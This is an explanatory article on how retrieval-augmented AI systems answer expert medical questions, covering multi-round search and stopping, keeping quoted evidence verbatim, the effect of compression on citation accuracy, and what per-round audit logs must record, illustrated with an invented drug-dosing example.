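# Inspectable evidence and audit trails in retrieval-augmented AI for expert questions

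## How does a system that retrieves evidence answer an expert question?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program first looks through documents for text relevant to the question. A large language model then receives the question and that text, and uses both to write its answer. Developers build such systems for medicine, law and science, where the documents may be drug labels, court decisions or journal articles.

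A language model's knowledge stops at its training date, and retrieval helps make up for this limit. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), connects the limit with models' tendency to invent facts when a question is new or obscure. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that updating a document collection is faster and cheaper than retraining a model, and that retrieval reduces errors on specialised questions without eliminating them. Another advantage, according to the same paper, is that the system can show readers the text it retrieved, which lets them review and audit the answer. Review and audit depend on the system keeping the retrieved evidence in its original, readable form and logging each round of searching so that someone can reconstruct the run later.

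### Why expert questions are a special case

Someone who asks for a museum's opening hours soon finds out whether the answer was right, but a doctor who asks for the dose of an unfamiliar drug may not, because a wrong number looks much like a right one. A wrong dose can harm the patient.

In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of about 950,000 US clinicians and the 270 million queries they sent over two and a half years to OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical information. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9 percent of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the study, reports that between 35 and 88 percent of questions fell outside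 the asker's field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The study measured only use, so it is unknown whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care.

Spotting a wrong answer seems to depend on what the reader already knows, though the evidence is thin. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) put 70 real questions that clinicians had sent to a hospital's drug information centre to ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model that gave no references. A specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years of experience found factual errors in 39 of the answers, a first-year resident in 32, and a resident with four years of experience in 23. The model is long out of date, each level of experience had a single rater, and the raters agreed poorly on what counted as an error, so the figures are weak evidence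 about current chatbots. They do suggest that trained doctors can miss mistakes that a specialist finds. Some of the mistakes were serious. One answer recommended monitoring a class of blood thinners with a laboratory test that does not work for them, which could have led to bleeding or clots.

Laypeople have less knowledge with which to judge an answer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants gave similar ratings to doctors' answers and to AI answers that physicians had labelled inaccurate. The results in *But it sounded confident* are more encouraging. Users often recognised inaccurate medical advice, though they sometimes missed it, most often when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low in risk. If readers cannot reliably judge an answer from its text alone, they need something else to check it against, which retrieval can provide.

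### From documents to a cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, often a paragraph or a few hundred words long, because whole documents are too long to compare with a question or to give to the model in large numbers. A split in the wrong place can separate a dose from the footnote that restricts it.

The system then builds an index, the data structure that makes the passages searchable. A sparse index matches words, usually with a scoring formula called BM25, which ranks a passage higher when it contains more of the query's words and gives rare words more weight. A dense index matches approximate meaning, using a neural network called an encoder to turn each passage into a vector (a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more) so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.

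When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the search returns the *k* passages that match it best. Huang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *SEMA-RAG*, a medical question-answering system, write the rule in roughly this form:

TopK(q) = the k passages D with the largest ⟨E_qry(q), E_doc(D)⟩

Here E_qry and E_doc are the encoders for queries and documents, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. In their system *k* is 16, and the corpus consists of medical textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of clinical review articles. *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) uses cosine similarity, which is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one, and keeps the top five passages. Some systems add a reranking step, in which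 a slower model compares the query with each candidate more closely and re-sorts the list.

The score measures how closely a passage matches the subject of the question, not whether the passage is true or still in force. An old guideline and the revision that replaced it can therefore score almost the same unless the developers build dates into the search.

The harness, the software around the model that runs its searches, then assembles the model's context from the instructions, the question, and the passages, each with an identifier. More passages do not always help. Mishra and colleagues point to the "lost in the middle" effect, the tendency of models to overlook relevant text in the middle of a long input. The model generates its answer one word or word fragment at a time, drawing on the passages and on what it learned in training. If the instructions require citations, the model writes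 a passage's identifier after a statement, and the harness turns the identifier into a link. Because the model generates the citation in the same way as the rest of the text, a citation does not establish whether the model used the passage to produce the statement.

### Searching in rounds

One search is often not enough. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the native country of the director of *Home Alone*. A first search may find the director's name, Chris Columbus, but not his country, and nobody could have included his name in the first query without already knowing it.

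Their system therefore works in a loop. At the start of each round, a small model, the judge, reads the question and the evidence gathered so far and outputs yes or no on whether the evidence suffices. If the output is no, the judge also gives a structured description of the gap, which in the example would be the entity "Chris Columbus" and the missing attribute, country of birth. The harness appends this description to the original question and searches again. Another model picks relevant sentences from the six documents returned to add to the evidence. After a yes, or after four rounds, a separate model writes the answer.

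The gain depends on the type of question. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need more than one document, the loop's answers exactly matched the reference answers 43.3 percent of the time, compared with 32.7 percent for SIM-RAG, an earlier multi-round system with the same answering model and the same word-based search. On TriviaQA, where a single article often holds the answer, the difference was 1.3 percentage points.

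Clinical questions can have the same chained structure. In one examination question that Huang and colleagues follow through their system, a 62-year-old develops pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke, and the task is to identify the most likely microorganism. The first search returns general text on pneumonia after strokes. The model marks this as insufficient because it doesn't separate the possible causes by length of hospital stay, and writes a new query comparing hospital-acquired with community-acquired pneumonia. The second search finds that *Staphylococcus aureus* is a common cause when the illness begins five or more days after admission. The model marks the evidence as sufficient and correctly picks that answer. A system with a single search wrongly picked the usual cause outside hospitals. Over all 1,273 questions in a set from the US medical licensing examination, Huang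 and colleagues' system scored 89.95 percent when it could search repeatedly and 83.58 percent when limited to one search.

When to stop searching is then an important decision, and developers handle it in different ways. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) leaves it to the answering model, which is prompted to answer if it has enough information and otherwise to write a refined query. In the final round, the harness adds an instruction that the model must answer. An answer given under that instruction may read the same as one based on ample evidence. The system in *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition* (2026) bases the decision on the amount of text collected, an estimate of how much of the question that text covers, and a cap on the number of rounds.

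Mishra and colleagues model the retrieval loop as a partially observable decision process. The knowledge needed to answer the question is somewhere in the corpus, but the system observes only what its searches return. It uses that partial view to choose its next action, and one of the options is STOP. When the system judges its evidence sufficient, it is therefore judging only the passages it has retrieved, and it cannot account for a contradicting document that no search has returned.

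Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their own system's loop may still settle on incomplete evidence if critical evidence is missing or outdated. The loop can also stop too early, when the evidence it has is correct but not enough to answer the question. In a question about septic shock, the system correctly established that the bacterium was Gram-negative, which ruled out two of the four options. It then stopped and chose the wrong one of the remaining two.

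*HALT* (2026) proposes a stricter test that checks every step the question requires, so that one strong fact cannot be mistaken for a complete chain. This helps when a person or system can list the steps correctly beforehand. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) evaluates a learned stopping policy that used fewer searches while keeping the loss of accuracy within a preset limit of two percentage points. It still concludes that safe stopping "is not established".

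### What a person can read afterwards

A run of this kind can leave a person two things to inspect. One is the source text used as evidence, kept word for word with its location and version. In Li and colleagues' system, the model that selects evidence can output only sentence numbers, and ordinary software copies those sentences from the source, so the model cannot rephrase them. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, by contrast, a language model rewrites the retrieved passages to make them shorter and less repetitive before the answering model sees them, so anyone who inspected that context would be reading a paraphrase.

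The other is the per-round log, or audit trail, which stores what the system searched for, found, kept, discarded and decided in each round. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. It calls for developers to log, among other things, the influence of retrieved information on decisions. This is demanding because it is much harder to show that a passage made a difference than to show that it was in the context.

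Inspectable evidence and audit trails serve different people, and a system can have one without the other. A doctor with a patient waiting can read a cited passage but has little use for a record of the eleven others the system discarded. An investigator who wants to know why the system missed something needs that record. A system can display exact quotations and keep no log, or keep a detailed log that contains only summaries of what it read.

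Inspectable evidence and an audit trail show what went into the network, what came out, and which steps the harness took in between. They don't show how the network computed its output. That is the subject of interpretability in the narrow sense, which studies the numbers that pass through the network's layers and what those numbers represent. An interpretability researcher might ask which internal features turned a guideline and a laboratory value into a dose. The log may include the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is also output, and the log doesn't show how closely it follows the underlying computation.

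### An invented example: drug X

In 21 of the 70 queries that Krichevsky and colleagues collected, clinicians asked about dosage, for instance in patients whose kidneys or liver worked poorly. In an invented example of such a question, a doctor wants to know the right dose of drug X for a patient with a kidney clearance of 28 ml/min. Clearance measures how much blood the kidneys clear of a substance each minute, and a healthy young adult's is around 100 ml/min or more. When clearance is low, a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys builds up, and a normal dose can become an overdose.

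| | Text | System's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | The standard dose of drug X is 10 mg | Insufficient: nothing on reduced kidney function |
| Round 2 | A 2019 guideline halves the dose when clearance is below 25 ml/min | Sufficient: stop and answer |
| Never retrieved | A 2025 revision of the guideline raises the threshold to 30 ml/min | None |

Since 28 is above 25, the system answers 10 mg and cites the 2019 guideline. A doctor who opens the citation finds the exact sentence in a real guideline, and the dose follows correctly from it. But the 2025 revision raised the threshold above 28, so the correct dose is now 5 mg and the patient receives twice that.

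## What does it mean for evidence to stay in its original form?

In the drug X example, the doctor could open the 2019 guideline and read the exact sentence the answer was based on. To make this possible, the system must quote the source word for word, show where the quote appears, and point to a fixed version of the source. It must also include enough surrounding text to show what the quote applies to, in a form that the person checking can read.

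A system can meet some of these conditions but not others. Suppose the guideline's sentence is "Halve the dose when clearance is below 25 ml/min."

- Unchanged words: a model retypes the sentence, gets a digit wrong, and the system displays "below 35 ml/min" in quotation marks.
- A known place: the quotation is exact, but the citation gives only the title of a 60-page guideline, and the doctor has to hunt for the sentence.
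- A fixed version: the citation links to a web page, and the publisher has since replaced the text.
- Enough surrounding text: the quotation leaves out the sentence before it, which limits the rule to the intravenous form of the drug.
- Readability: the system keeps the passage only as a list of numbers for the model, or the source sits behind a paywall.

A fixed version may be out of date, so the 2019 guideline could meet every condition on this list and still lead to the wrong dose. There is also no general rule for how much surrounding text is enough, since a term may be defined forty pages earlier. A reasonable compromise is to show the quotation inside its paragraph and link to the whole document.

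### From a whole document to a vector

Most systems change the text at least once between the document collection and the model. Each change makes the evidence shorter or easier for the model to process, but also removes something a person could use to check it.

| Form | Drug X | What an inspector loses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | The 60-page guideline | Nothing, though finding the rule takes time |
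| Passage | The paragraph on reduced kidney function | Definitions, footnotes and exceptions elsewhere |
| Extracted quotation | "Halve the dose when clearance is below 25 ml/min." | Neighbouring sentences that limit the rule |
| Paraphrase or summary | "Reduce the dose in severe kidney disease." | The wording, the threshold and the size of the reduction |
| Pruned text | "Halve dose clearance 25" | Small words, here "below", and often the location |
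| Vector | 0.12, −0.87, 0.05, … | Everything a person could read |

The order is rough. The pruned text in the table keeps the number that the summary loses.

Cutting a passage or quotation from a source does little harm if the system records where it was cut, because readers can then go back to the surrounding text. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026) call this property reversibility in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a survey of how language models compress what they have read. They count a method as reversible if it can retrieve dropped content when a later question needs it. Systems that keep the full text in searchable storage meet this definition, but summarisation alone does not.

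Even a short quotation is unreliable if a language model generates it, because nothing forces each word fragment to match the source. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a document and asked them to reproduce a particular part exactly. Three small open models succeeded on 6 to 19 percent of the tasks with clauses from company contracts and 41 to 77 percent of those with passages from biomedical articles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of three other models, succeeded on 56 percent of the contract tasks.

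The scoring counted an extra sentence as a failure, just as it did a wrong word, and the contract task also required the models to pick out the right clauses and put them into a structured format. The figures therefore overstate how often the models changed the wording itself. Still, the models did alter and omit text. One changed a capital letter to lowercase in the middle of a long key. Another, asked for a complete laboratory procedure, returned only the first sentence, omitting the treatment of the control cells, which a reader would need to judge the experiment. Training on several hundred similar examples raised the small models' contract scores to between 90 and 99 percent.

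### What a summary does to a threshold

Summarizing a text means changing its words. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) lists the loss of details and conditions as a main risk of condensing stored information. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) classifies the errors. A summary can omit a condition, weaken it, change a value, reverse a "not", or apply a rule to the wrong group of cases.

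The summary of drug X in the table contains several of these errors. It omits the number 25, changes "halve" to "reduce", and turns low clearance, which is a measurement, into a disease. If the answering model receives only this summary, it may recommend a lower dose for the patient, whose clearance is 28, because doctors commonly call kidney function severely reduced when clearance is between 15 and 29. If the model then chooses to halve the dose, it will recommend 5 mg.

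That dose happens to be correct under the 2025 revision, but the answer cites the 2019 guideline, under which a patient at 28 receives the full 10 mg. A doctor who opens the guideline will notice that the cited sentence does not support the answer. If the doctor sees only the summary, the answer and evidence will appear to agree, and the doctor will not learn that the citation is wrong or that the dose is right by accident.

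Another patient, an 85-year-old with a clearance of 22, may have no diagnosis of kidney disease. A model that applies the summary literally would recommend 10 mg for this patient, although both versions of the guideline call for 5 mg.

Trukhina and Vashkelis propose keeping a link from each condensed statement to its source, and falling back on the original text when the software's confidence in an important item is low. They count exact numbers and negations as important, so the threshold for drug X would qualify. The cut-off values in their rule are illustrative, and they recommend tuning them before relying on them.

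Some loss is unavoidable in any sufficiently compressed form, whether it consists of words or of numbers. Colaco and Lahjouji derive a lower limit on the error rate, in roughly this form:

P(error) ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

N is the number of possible answers, H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before the model consults its compressed memory, and B is the number of bits the memory can hold. With 1,024 equally likely answers, H is 10. A 4-bit memory would then lead to a wrong answer at least half the time, since (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 0.5.

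Real summaries can be much longer than that, but software often writes them before anyone has asked a question, so the space has to cover everything somebody might ask. Such a summary will usually still contain enough to answer a question about the general drift of a guideline, but it may omit an exact threshold.

### Text that only a model can read

Some newer methods use vectors for more than search, giving them to the model in place of the passages. *One Token per Multimodal Evidence* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) turns each piece of evidence, such as a sentence or an image, into a single vector and discards the original.

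This greatly reduces how much the model reads. On two sets of multi-step questions from outside the training data, it read about 71 tokens (words or word fragments) per question, compared with 219 for the strongest conventional search method. Its answers scored lower for word overlap with the reference answers, at 28.0 out of 100 compared with 31.7 for the conventional method.

A separate decoder can turn a vector back into text only roughly, and the new text it generates may differ from the evidence on the point in dispute. Discarding the original also has little benefit when the evidence is text. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a vector of this kind can take up more storage than the short text it replaces, while the savings come from images.

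### What compression does to citations

In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) measured how shortening the evidence affects citation quality. The same seven-billion-parameter model wrote all the answers and cited numbered pieces of the text it received. Only the method of shortening differed. The test used 944 general-knowledge questions from ASQA and 976 questions about research papers from QASPER.

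Mody scored every citation twice, once against the text the model had received and once against the original source. The second comparison is simple for methods that copy whole sentences, because each sentence keeps its source number. Summaries have no such numbers, so the software searched for source sentences they might be based on. It took the ten with the most similar wording, and a second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, kept those that implied the content of the summary. The second model also scored the citations.

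The table shows the results on ASQA when Mody set each method to keep a quarter of the text. Precision is roughly the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

| Method | Share of text actually kept | Precision against the text received | Precision against the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Re-ranking and keeping the top results | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
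| Extracting sentences | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Summarising (RECOMP) | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Pruning words (LLMLingua-2) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The summarising system had the best citations in the experiment when judged against its own summaries, but nearly the worst when judged against the source. The pattern was the same for the research papers, with scores of 0.55 against the summaries and 0.06 against the source. Mody calls this "attribution laundering", meaning that a statement gets credit for agreeing with an intermediate text as though that text were the evidence.

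One question asked how many state parks Virginia has. The model answered 34 and cited document 1, which gave that number but was the summary and had no link to any source. In another case, the model answered that the retrieved documents did not name a killer, and it cited a summary that contained the same claim. To check that claim, a reader would have to go through the documents that the summary had replaced.

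The software found a matching source sentence for only about 41 percent of the summary pieces, and it will have missed some matches, for instance where a summary combined two sentences. The score of 0.12 therefore does not mean that 88 percent of the citations accompanied false statements. Nobody checked the judgments by hand, and the same model selected the sources and scored them. The summaries were also much shorter than the extracts.

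A different scoring model produced similar gaps on 100 questions from each set (0.78 against 0.13, and 0.44 against 0.01), so the effect does not seem to come from one faulty scorer. A person checking a summary faces the same problem as the software, because without a recorded link somebody has to search for the source.

The result for pruned text depends partly on how Mody built the system. The remaining words were verbatim from the sources, but the system didn't record which source each word came from. Another implementation could record this, though the fragments might still be hard to interpret.

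Extraction kept citations traceable, but responses contained fewer of the expected answers as the system selected fewer sentences. The share fell from 0.34 with the full text to 0.26 with a quarter of it and 0.15 with about a twentieth. Requiring verbatim sentences but leaving little room for them will therefore result in lost facts.

### The case for compression

A model runs faster and more cheaply on shorter input, and its answers do not necessarily get worse. *LatentPress* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) converts text into vectors that the model reads in place of words. On 500 questions about past conversations, the model answered 50.4 percent correctly with the history compressed 7.7 times and 49.0 percent with the full text. The difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so accuracy was about equal. With written summaries, the model answered only 18.4 percent correctly.

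On long documents, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 47.9 with the full text, 58.0 with fourfold compression, 52.2 with eightfold and 40.3 with sixteenfold. With eightfold compression, three models each took less than half a second per question, compared with 2.4 to 4.1 seconds with the full text.

These strong results do not carry over directly to guidelines and court decisions. In the conversation test, the system compressed only the assistant's turns and left the user's words intact. When it compressed both at the same rate, accuracy fell to between 6 and 12 percent, which suggests that the facts being tested were mostly in the user's turns. In the document test, the compressor had been trained on questions largely from the same collections, while the uncompressed baseline had not. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors are less interpretable and harder to debug than text.

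A developer could keep much of the saving without giving up the original by storing the text, letting the model read the vectors, and showing the text to the user. The doctor could still check the guideline, but would be reading something the model had not read, and could not tell from the vector whether it still contained the "25".

### Evidence shown and evidence read

The same gap can occur in text-only systems, often because of PDF files. A PDF mainly describes where characters go on a page, so extraction software has to work out the reading order. It may run two columns together, drop a footnote, or lose the "<" in "<25 ml/min". Scanned pages need optical character recognition (OCR), which can misread digits. The model then receives faulty text, even though the user sees the original page.

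*AtomCite* (2026) describes a tool that checks a claim separately against the OCR text and the image of the cited page. If either comparison contradicts the claim, the citation fails. If the cited page does not support the claim but a page up to two pages away does, the tool corrects the page number.

A second cause is division of labour between models. One may read the sources and write notes, and another may answer from the notes, while the interface links to the original pages. If the notes contain a mistake, the second model relies on it, but a user who follows the link sees only the original page and can't find the mistake there.

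The user can also see more text than the model received, because a link to the full guideline shows the footnote that the passage left out. This helps the doctor, because the footnote may reveal that the answer is wrong. But the same link could mislead an investigator who wants to know why the system made the mistake. The investigator might conclude that the model had ignored the footnote, and so needs the exact text that went into the model, including the extraction errors. A system that serves both has to keep the source page and the extracted text, and make clear which is which.

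Finally, a web page can change after the model has read it. If the publisher of the drug X guideline changes the figure on the page from 25 to 30 ml/min, a correct record of the old text will look like a misquotation to anyone who follows the link.

### Quoting without retyping

The most direct way to prevent altered quotations is to have ordinary software copy the text. A character offset is a quotation's position, counted in characters from the start of the text. For drug X, the record might show that the quotation starts at character 18,204 of the guideline's extracted text and runs for 49 characters. Software then copies those characters and displays them. The S2G-RAG system, in which a model outputs only sentence numbers, works on the same principle.

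An offset is valid for only one particular text. If the developers install new extraction software that treats line breaks differently, the same offsets will point to a different string.

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested two other techniques. One restricts the model as it writes a quotation, allowing only words that continue a piece of the cited document. The other lets the model write freely, then replaces its quotation with the most similar piece of the document if enough words match.

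Both techniques helped one of the two models a great deal. With only an instruction to quote verbatim, its quotations scored 12.8 out of 100 for overlap with the reference evidence on ASQA. The restriction raised this to 55.1 and the replacement to 61.9. On biomedical questions, the restriction raised the same model's score from 6.2 to 17.4 and the replacement raised it to 24.2. Either technique lowered the other model's score on the biomedical questions from 28.8 to about 21.

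Mechanical copying ensures that a quotation exists in the document, but the model still has to choose the right passage. The models generally found the right document more often than the right sentence. They also cited earlier documents more often, with 81.8 percent of the citations on the biomedical questions going to the first two of five documents.

Replacing the model's quotation with the source text afterwards can also hide an error. Yeginbergen and colleagues measure similarity by dividing the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words in both together, and they accept a match at 0.7. Suppose a guideline reads "Halve the dose when clearance is below 25 ml/min" and the model writes "35" instead of "25". The two sentences share eight of ten different words, which gives 0.8, so the software would accept the match and display the guideline's sentence. The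 user would see a correct quotation beside an answer that may rest on the wrong number. A careful system would therefore also keep the model's version and flag the difference.

### Fingerprints and snapshots

To find out whether a source has changed, software can compute a content fingerprint, or hash. This is a short string calculated from the text, and changing a single digit in the text produces a completely different string. An inspector recomputes the hash later and compares the two. (Applied to log entries in sequence, the same technique can expose tampering with a log.)

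*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search engines cite, used hashes in this way. The software hashed only the readable text of each cited page, so that a change in the page's code alone would not count as a change in content. It could not cover pages that blocked automated access, and its text extractor could not process PDFs. The lack of PDF support would be a serious gap for medical guidelines and research papers, which often come in that format, although a system that has downloaded a PDF can hash the file itself.

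A hash shows that a text has changed, but seeing what changed or recovering the old text requires a snapshot, a stored copy of the source as it was when the model read it. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool that checks the references in scientific manuscripts, lets authors supply saved copies of the web pages they cite and checks their claims against those copies. To avoid storing the wrong paper, the tool does not accept a downloaded file on a matching DOI (the standard identifier for a publication) alone, but also checks details such as the title, an author's surname and the year.

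With a snapshot, a hash and an offset, software can routinely check the quotation for drug X. It opens the stored guideline, confirms that the guideline's hash matches the record, extracts the 49 characters and compares them with the text on the screen. If both the hash and the text match, the quotation is authentic, but it may still not support the answer. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, therefore reports the integrity of the evidence and its support for a claim as separate results.

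Snapshots can expose confidential sources, such as patient records and legal files. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, advises against putting sensitive text directly into records that nobody can alter or delete. It recommends storing references and hashes in those records and keeping the text in separate encrypted storage. *Actions with Receipts* recommends storing only the span that an audit needs, which protects privacy but can leave out the surrounding text needed to interpret a quotation.

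Hashes only partly solve the problem. Anyone with a copy of a document can compute its hash and check the record to see whether the system consulted it. Once an organisation deletes a snapshot at the end of its retention period, the hash is useful only if someone else has kept an identical copy.

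## What must a per-round log record?

A snapshot of the 2019 guideline can't explain why the system missed the 2025 revision. An investigator would look for the reason in the per-round log. For the drug X run, a fairly complete log might look like this, with the passages shortened:

| Field | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | drug X dose adult | drug X dose low kidney clearance |
| Index version | 2 March 2026 | 2 March 2026 |
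| Passages returned, by rank | 1. Drug label: "The standard dose of drug X is 10 mg"; 2. Drug label: side effects; 3. Review: drug X in older patients | 1. 2019 guideline: "Halve the dose when clearance is below 25 ml/min."; 2. Review: estimating clearance; 3. Drug label: storage |
| Passed to the model | 1 | 1 |
| Discarded | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Judgement and reason | Insufficient: nothing on reduced kidney function | Sufficient: found the threshold for a lower dose |
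| Next query | drug X dose low kidney clearance | None |
| Stopping reason | Did not stop | Sufficient evidence |
| Prompt | Dosing prompt, version 7 | Dosing prompt, version 7 |
| Model requested / model that answered | A / A | A / B |
| Errors and retries | None | Model A timed out twice; harness switched to model B |

### What each field is for

The exact query shows what the system searched for, which can differ from what the doctor asked. The query in round 2 leaves out the patient's figure of 28 ml/min. That did no harm here, but if the doctor had asked about the intravenous form and the query had left out "intravenous", the search might have returned the rule for tablets.

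The index version determines which documents the search could have returned. If the log records that version, an investigator can check whether the 2025 revision was in the index on the day of the run.

The log should record the text and rank of every passage the search returned. It should also mark which passages the harness passed to the model, because many systems discard most of what they retrieve. If the search had ranked the revision third and the harness had dropped it, the fault would lie with the cut-off, not the search. A log of only the passages the model read would not show whether the search missed the revision or the harness dropped it.

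The log should record a reason with each sufficiency judgement. If the log contains only "sufficient", a reviewer can't tell whether the model compared 28 with 25 or merely found a passage that mentioned kidneys. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models from training to use, gives decisions their own entries, and the same approach suits the decision to stop searching. The reason is still only something a model wrote, so a reviewer should be able to compare it with what the search returned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this distinction between observations, such as a search result or an error code, and interpretations, such as a model's statement about what the result means.

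The next query shows whether the system went on to search for what was missing. The stopping reason shows whether the system answered because the evidence seemed sufficient or because it had run out of rounds. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, recommends passing this history from step to step during the run so that the system can detect needless repeats.

A change in the prompt or the model can change the answer, so the log must record the version of each. It should name both the model the harness requested and the model that answered, since the two differ in round 2.

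Errors and retries are easy to leave out of a log because the run continued anyway, but without them a search that timed out can look like one that found nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for every retry to be recorded with the attempt it repeats and the reason for it. It also warns against deleting runs that failed for technical reasons, since reviewers could then no longer distinguish the system's own mistakes from failures in the equipment around it.

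The entries also need links between them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 run records from a system that develops financial trading strategies. A language model acting as the auditor had to find particular pieces of evidence and give their exact location and hash. It found all of them when the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, 43.2 percent when the same files were in no order, and 27.6 percent when it had only the final files. Software could replay the decisions of all 44 runs from the organised records and of none from the others. A record had to meet several conditions at once to pass the replay test, so the records that failed could still be useful.

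### How one missing field can block an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on what a system did.

| Condition | Auditor's question | In the drug X run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log has enough detail to reconstruct both searches |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It includes the timeouts and the switch to model B |
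| Policy checkability | Did the system follow the rules? | An auditor can test a rule about outdated guidelines |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | It names the component behind each step and the person who started the run |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Nobody can alter an entry unnoticed |

The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, the protection of the log against false entries.

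Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways, because a log can mention every action and still be of little use. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the log keeps for those actions. Suppose a system's only relevant actions are two searches, and reconstructing each one requires the query, the index version, the passages and the time. A log that keeps only the time of each search has an action coverage rate of 2/2 and a record fidelity of 1/4.

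It is hard to tell whether a log covers the full lifecycle, because a missing retry entry could mean either that there was no retry or that nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary, but they treat the problem as open. For the same reason, "None" in the error field for round 1 is more informative than an empty cell.

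Their formal result concerns policy checkability. They consider rules that software can check mechanically, and they allow three outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. In simplified notation:

If F_rule ⊄ F_log, then the rule is undecidable from the log.

F_rule is the set of fields that the rule requires, and F_log is the set of all fields that an auditor can recover from the relevant entries. Deciding whether the rule was followed takes every field in F_rule. If one of them is absent from all the relevant entries, combining those entries can't supply it, so the auditor can't conclude either "comply" or "violate".

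A per-round log must record the index version, because without it nobody can tell what the search could have found. Suppose a hospital forbids the system to cite a guideline when the index contains a newer version, and the system cites one that was revised in 2025. If nobody had added the revision to the index, the system complied. If the revision was there and the search failed to return it, the system broke the rule. The log would show the same queries, passages and judgements in both cases, and recording more events in the same format, with timings and token counts, would not help the hospital tell them apart.

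Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't deep. Most of the difficulty is in working out which fields a rule requires. If the hospital kept the time of each search and a separate history of index updates, an auditor could infer the index version, so the log wouldn't need to record it. A developer therefore has to think of the likely questions before choosing the fields. The result also covers only mechanical rules. Even with a complete log, deciding whether 10 mg was safe for this patient requires medical judgement.

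Detailed recording need not slow a system down much. Members of the same group built a layer that checks and records agents' actions, and it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action over 1,000 actions. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of all five conditions on one deployed system.

### Why support and influence are different relations

Even a log with every field filled in leaves some questions unanswered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes a run as a graph, a set of points joined by labelled arrows. Each point is either a piece of content, such as a passage or an answer, or an event, such as a search. The arrows stand for nine kinds of relation, grouped into four families by how someone can establish them.

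| Family | Relations | How to establish them | Example from drug X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | Mostly from the harness's log | The answering step received the guideline sentence |
| Causal | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually by changing something and running the step again | Without the sentence, the model would have answered differently |
| Derivation | Derive | By comparing content | The "25" in the answer comes from the guideline |
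| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | By judging the content of both texts, and for Invalidate also their dates and authority | The sentence justifies a full dose at 28 ml/min |

A passage supports a claim if accepting the passage as true gives enough reason to accept the claim, by a standard set in advance. This can hold even if the system never read the passage. A step in the run depends on a passage if the step would have gone differently without it, whether or not the passage is true.

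The 2019 guideline, together with the drug label, supports a dose of 10 mg for a patient at 28 ml/min. But the model might have answered 10 mg without the guideline, because it had already found the standard dose in round 1. The guideline would then support the answer without having influenced it. If a passage about kidney damage from another drug had instead led the model to lower the dose to 5 mg, that passage would have influenced the answer without supporting it. The harness would log both passages the same way, as text the model received.

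A citation doesn't settle either question. Wang and colleagues treat it as a declaration by the system. They count a citation error if a judge finds that the cited passage doesn't support the claim, and an attribution gap if a passage supports the claim but the system didn't cite it.

These distinctions affect how a developer should spend money on auditing. Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step, storing what is needed to rerun steps, and having people judge support under a fixed procedure. They advise against logging in finer detail, down to single word fragments, because a more detailed record of what the model received still doesn't show what influenced it. Their advice follows from the definitions, so it doesn't depend much on the survey's coverage, which is limited because the team chose the works by following citations and had no independent second coder.

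### Linking each claim to its evidence

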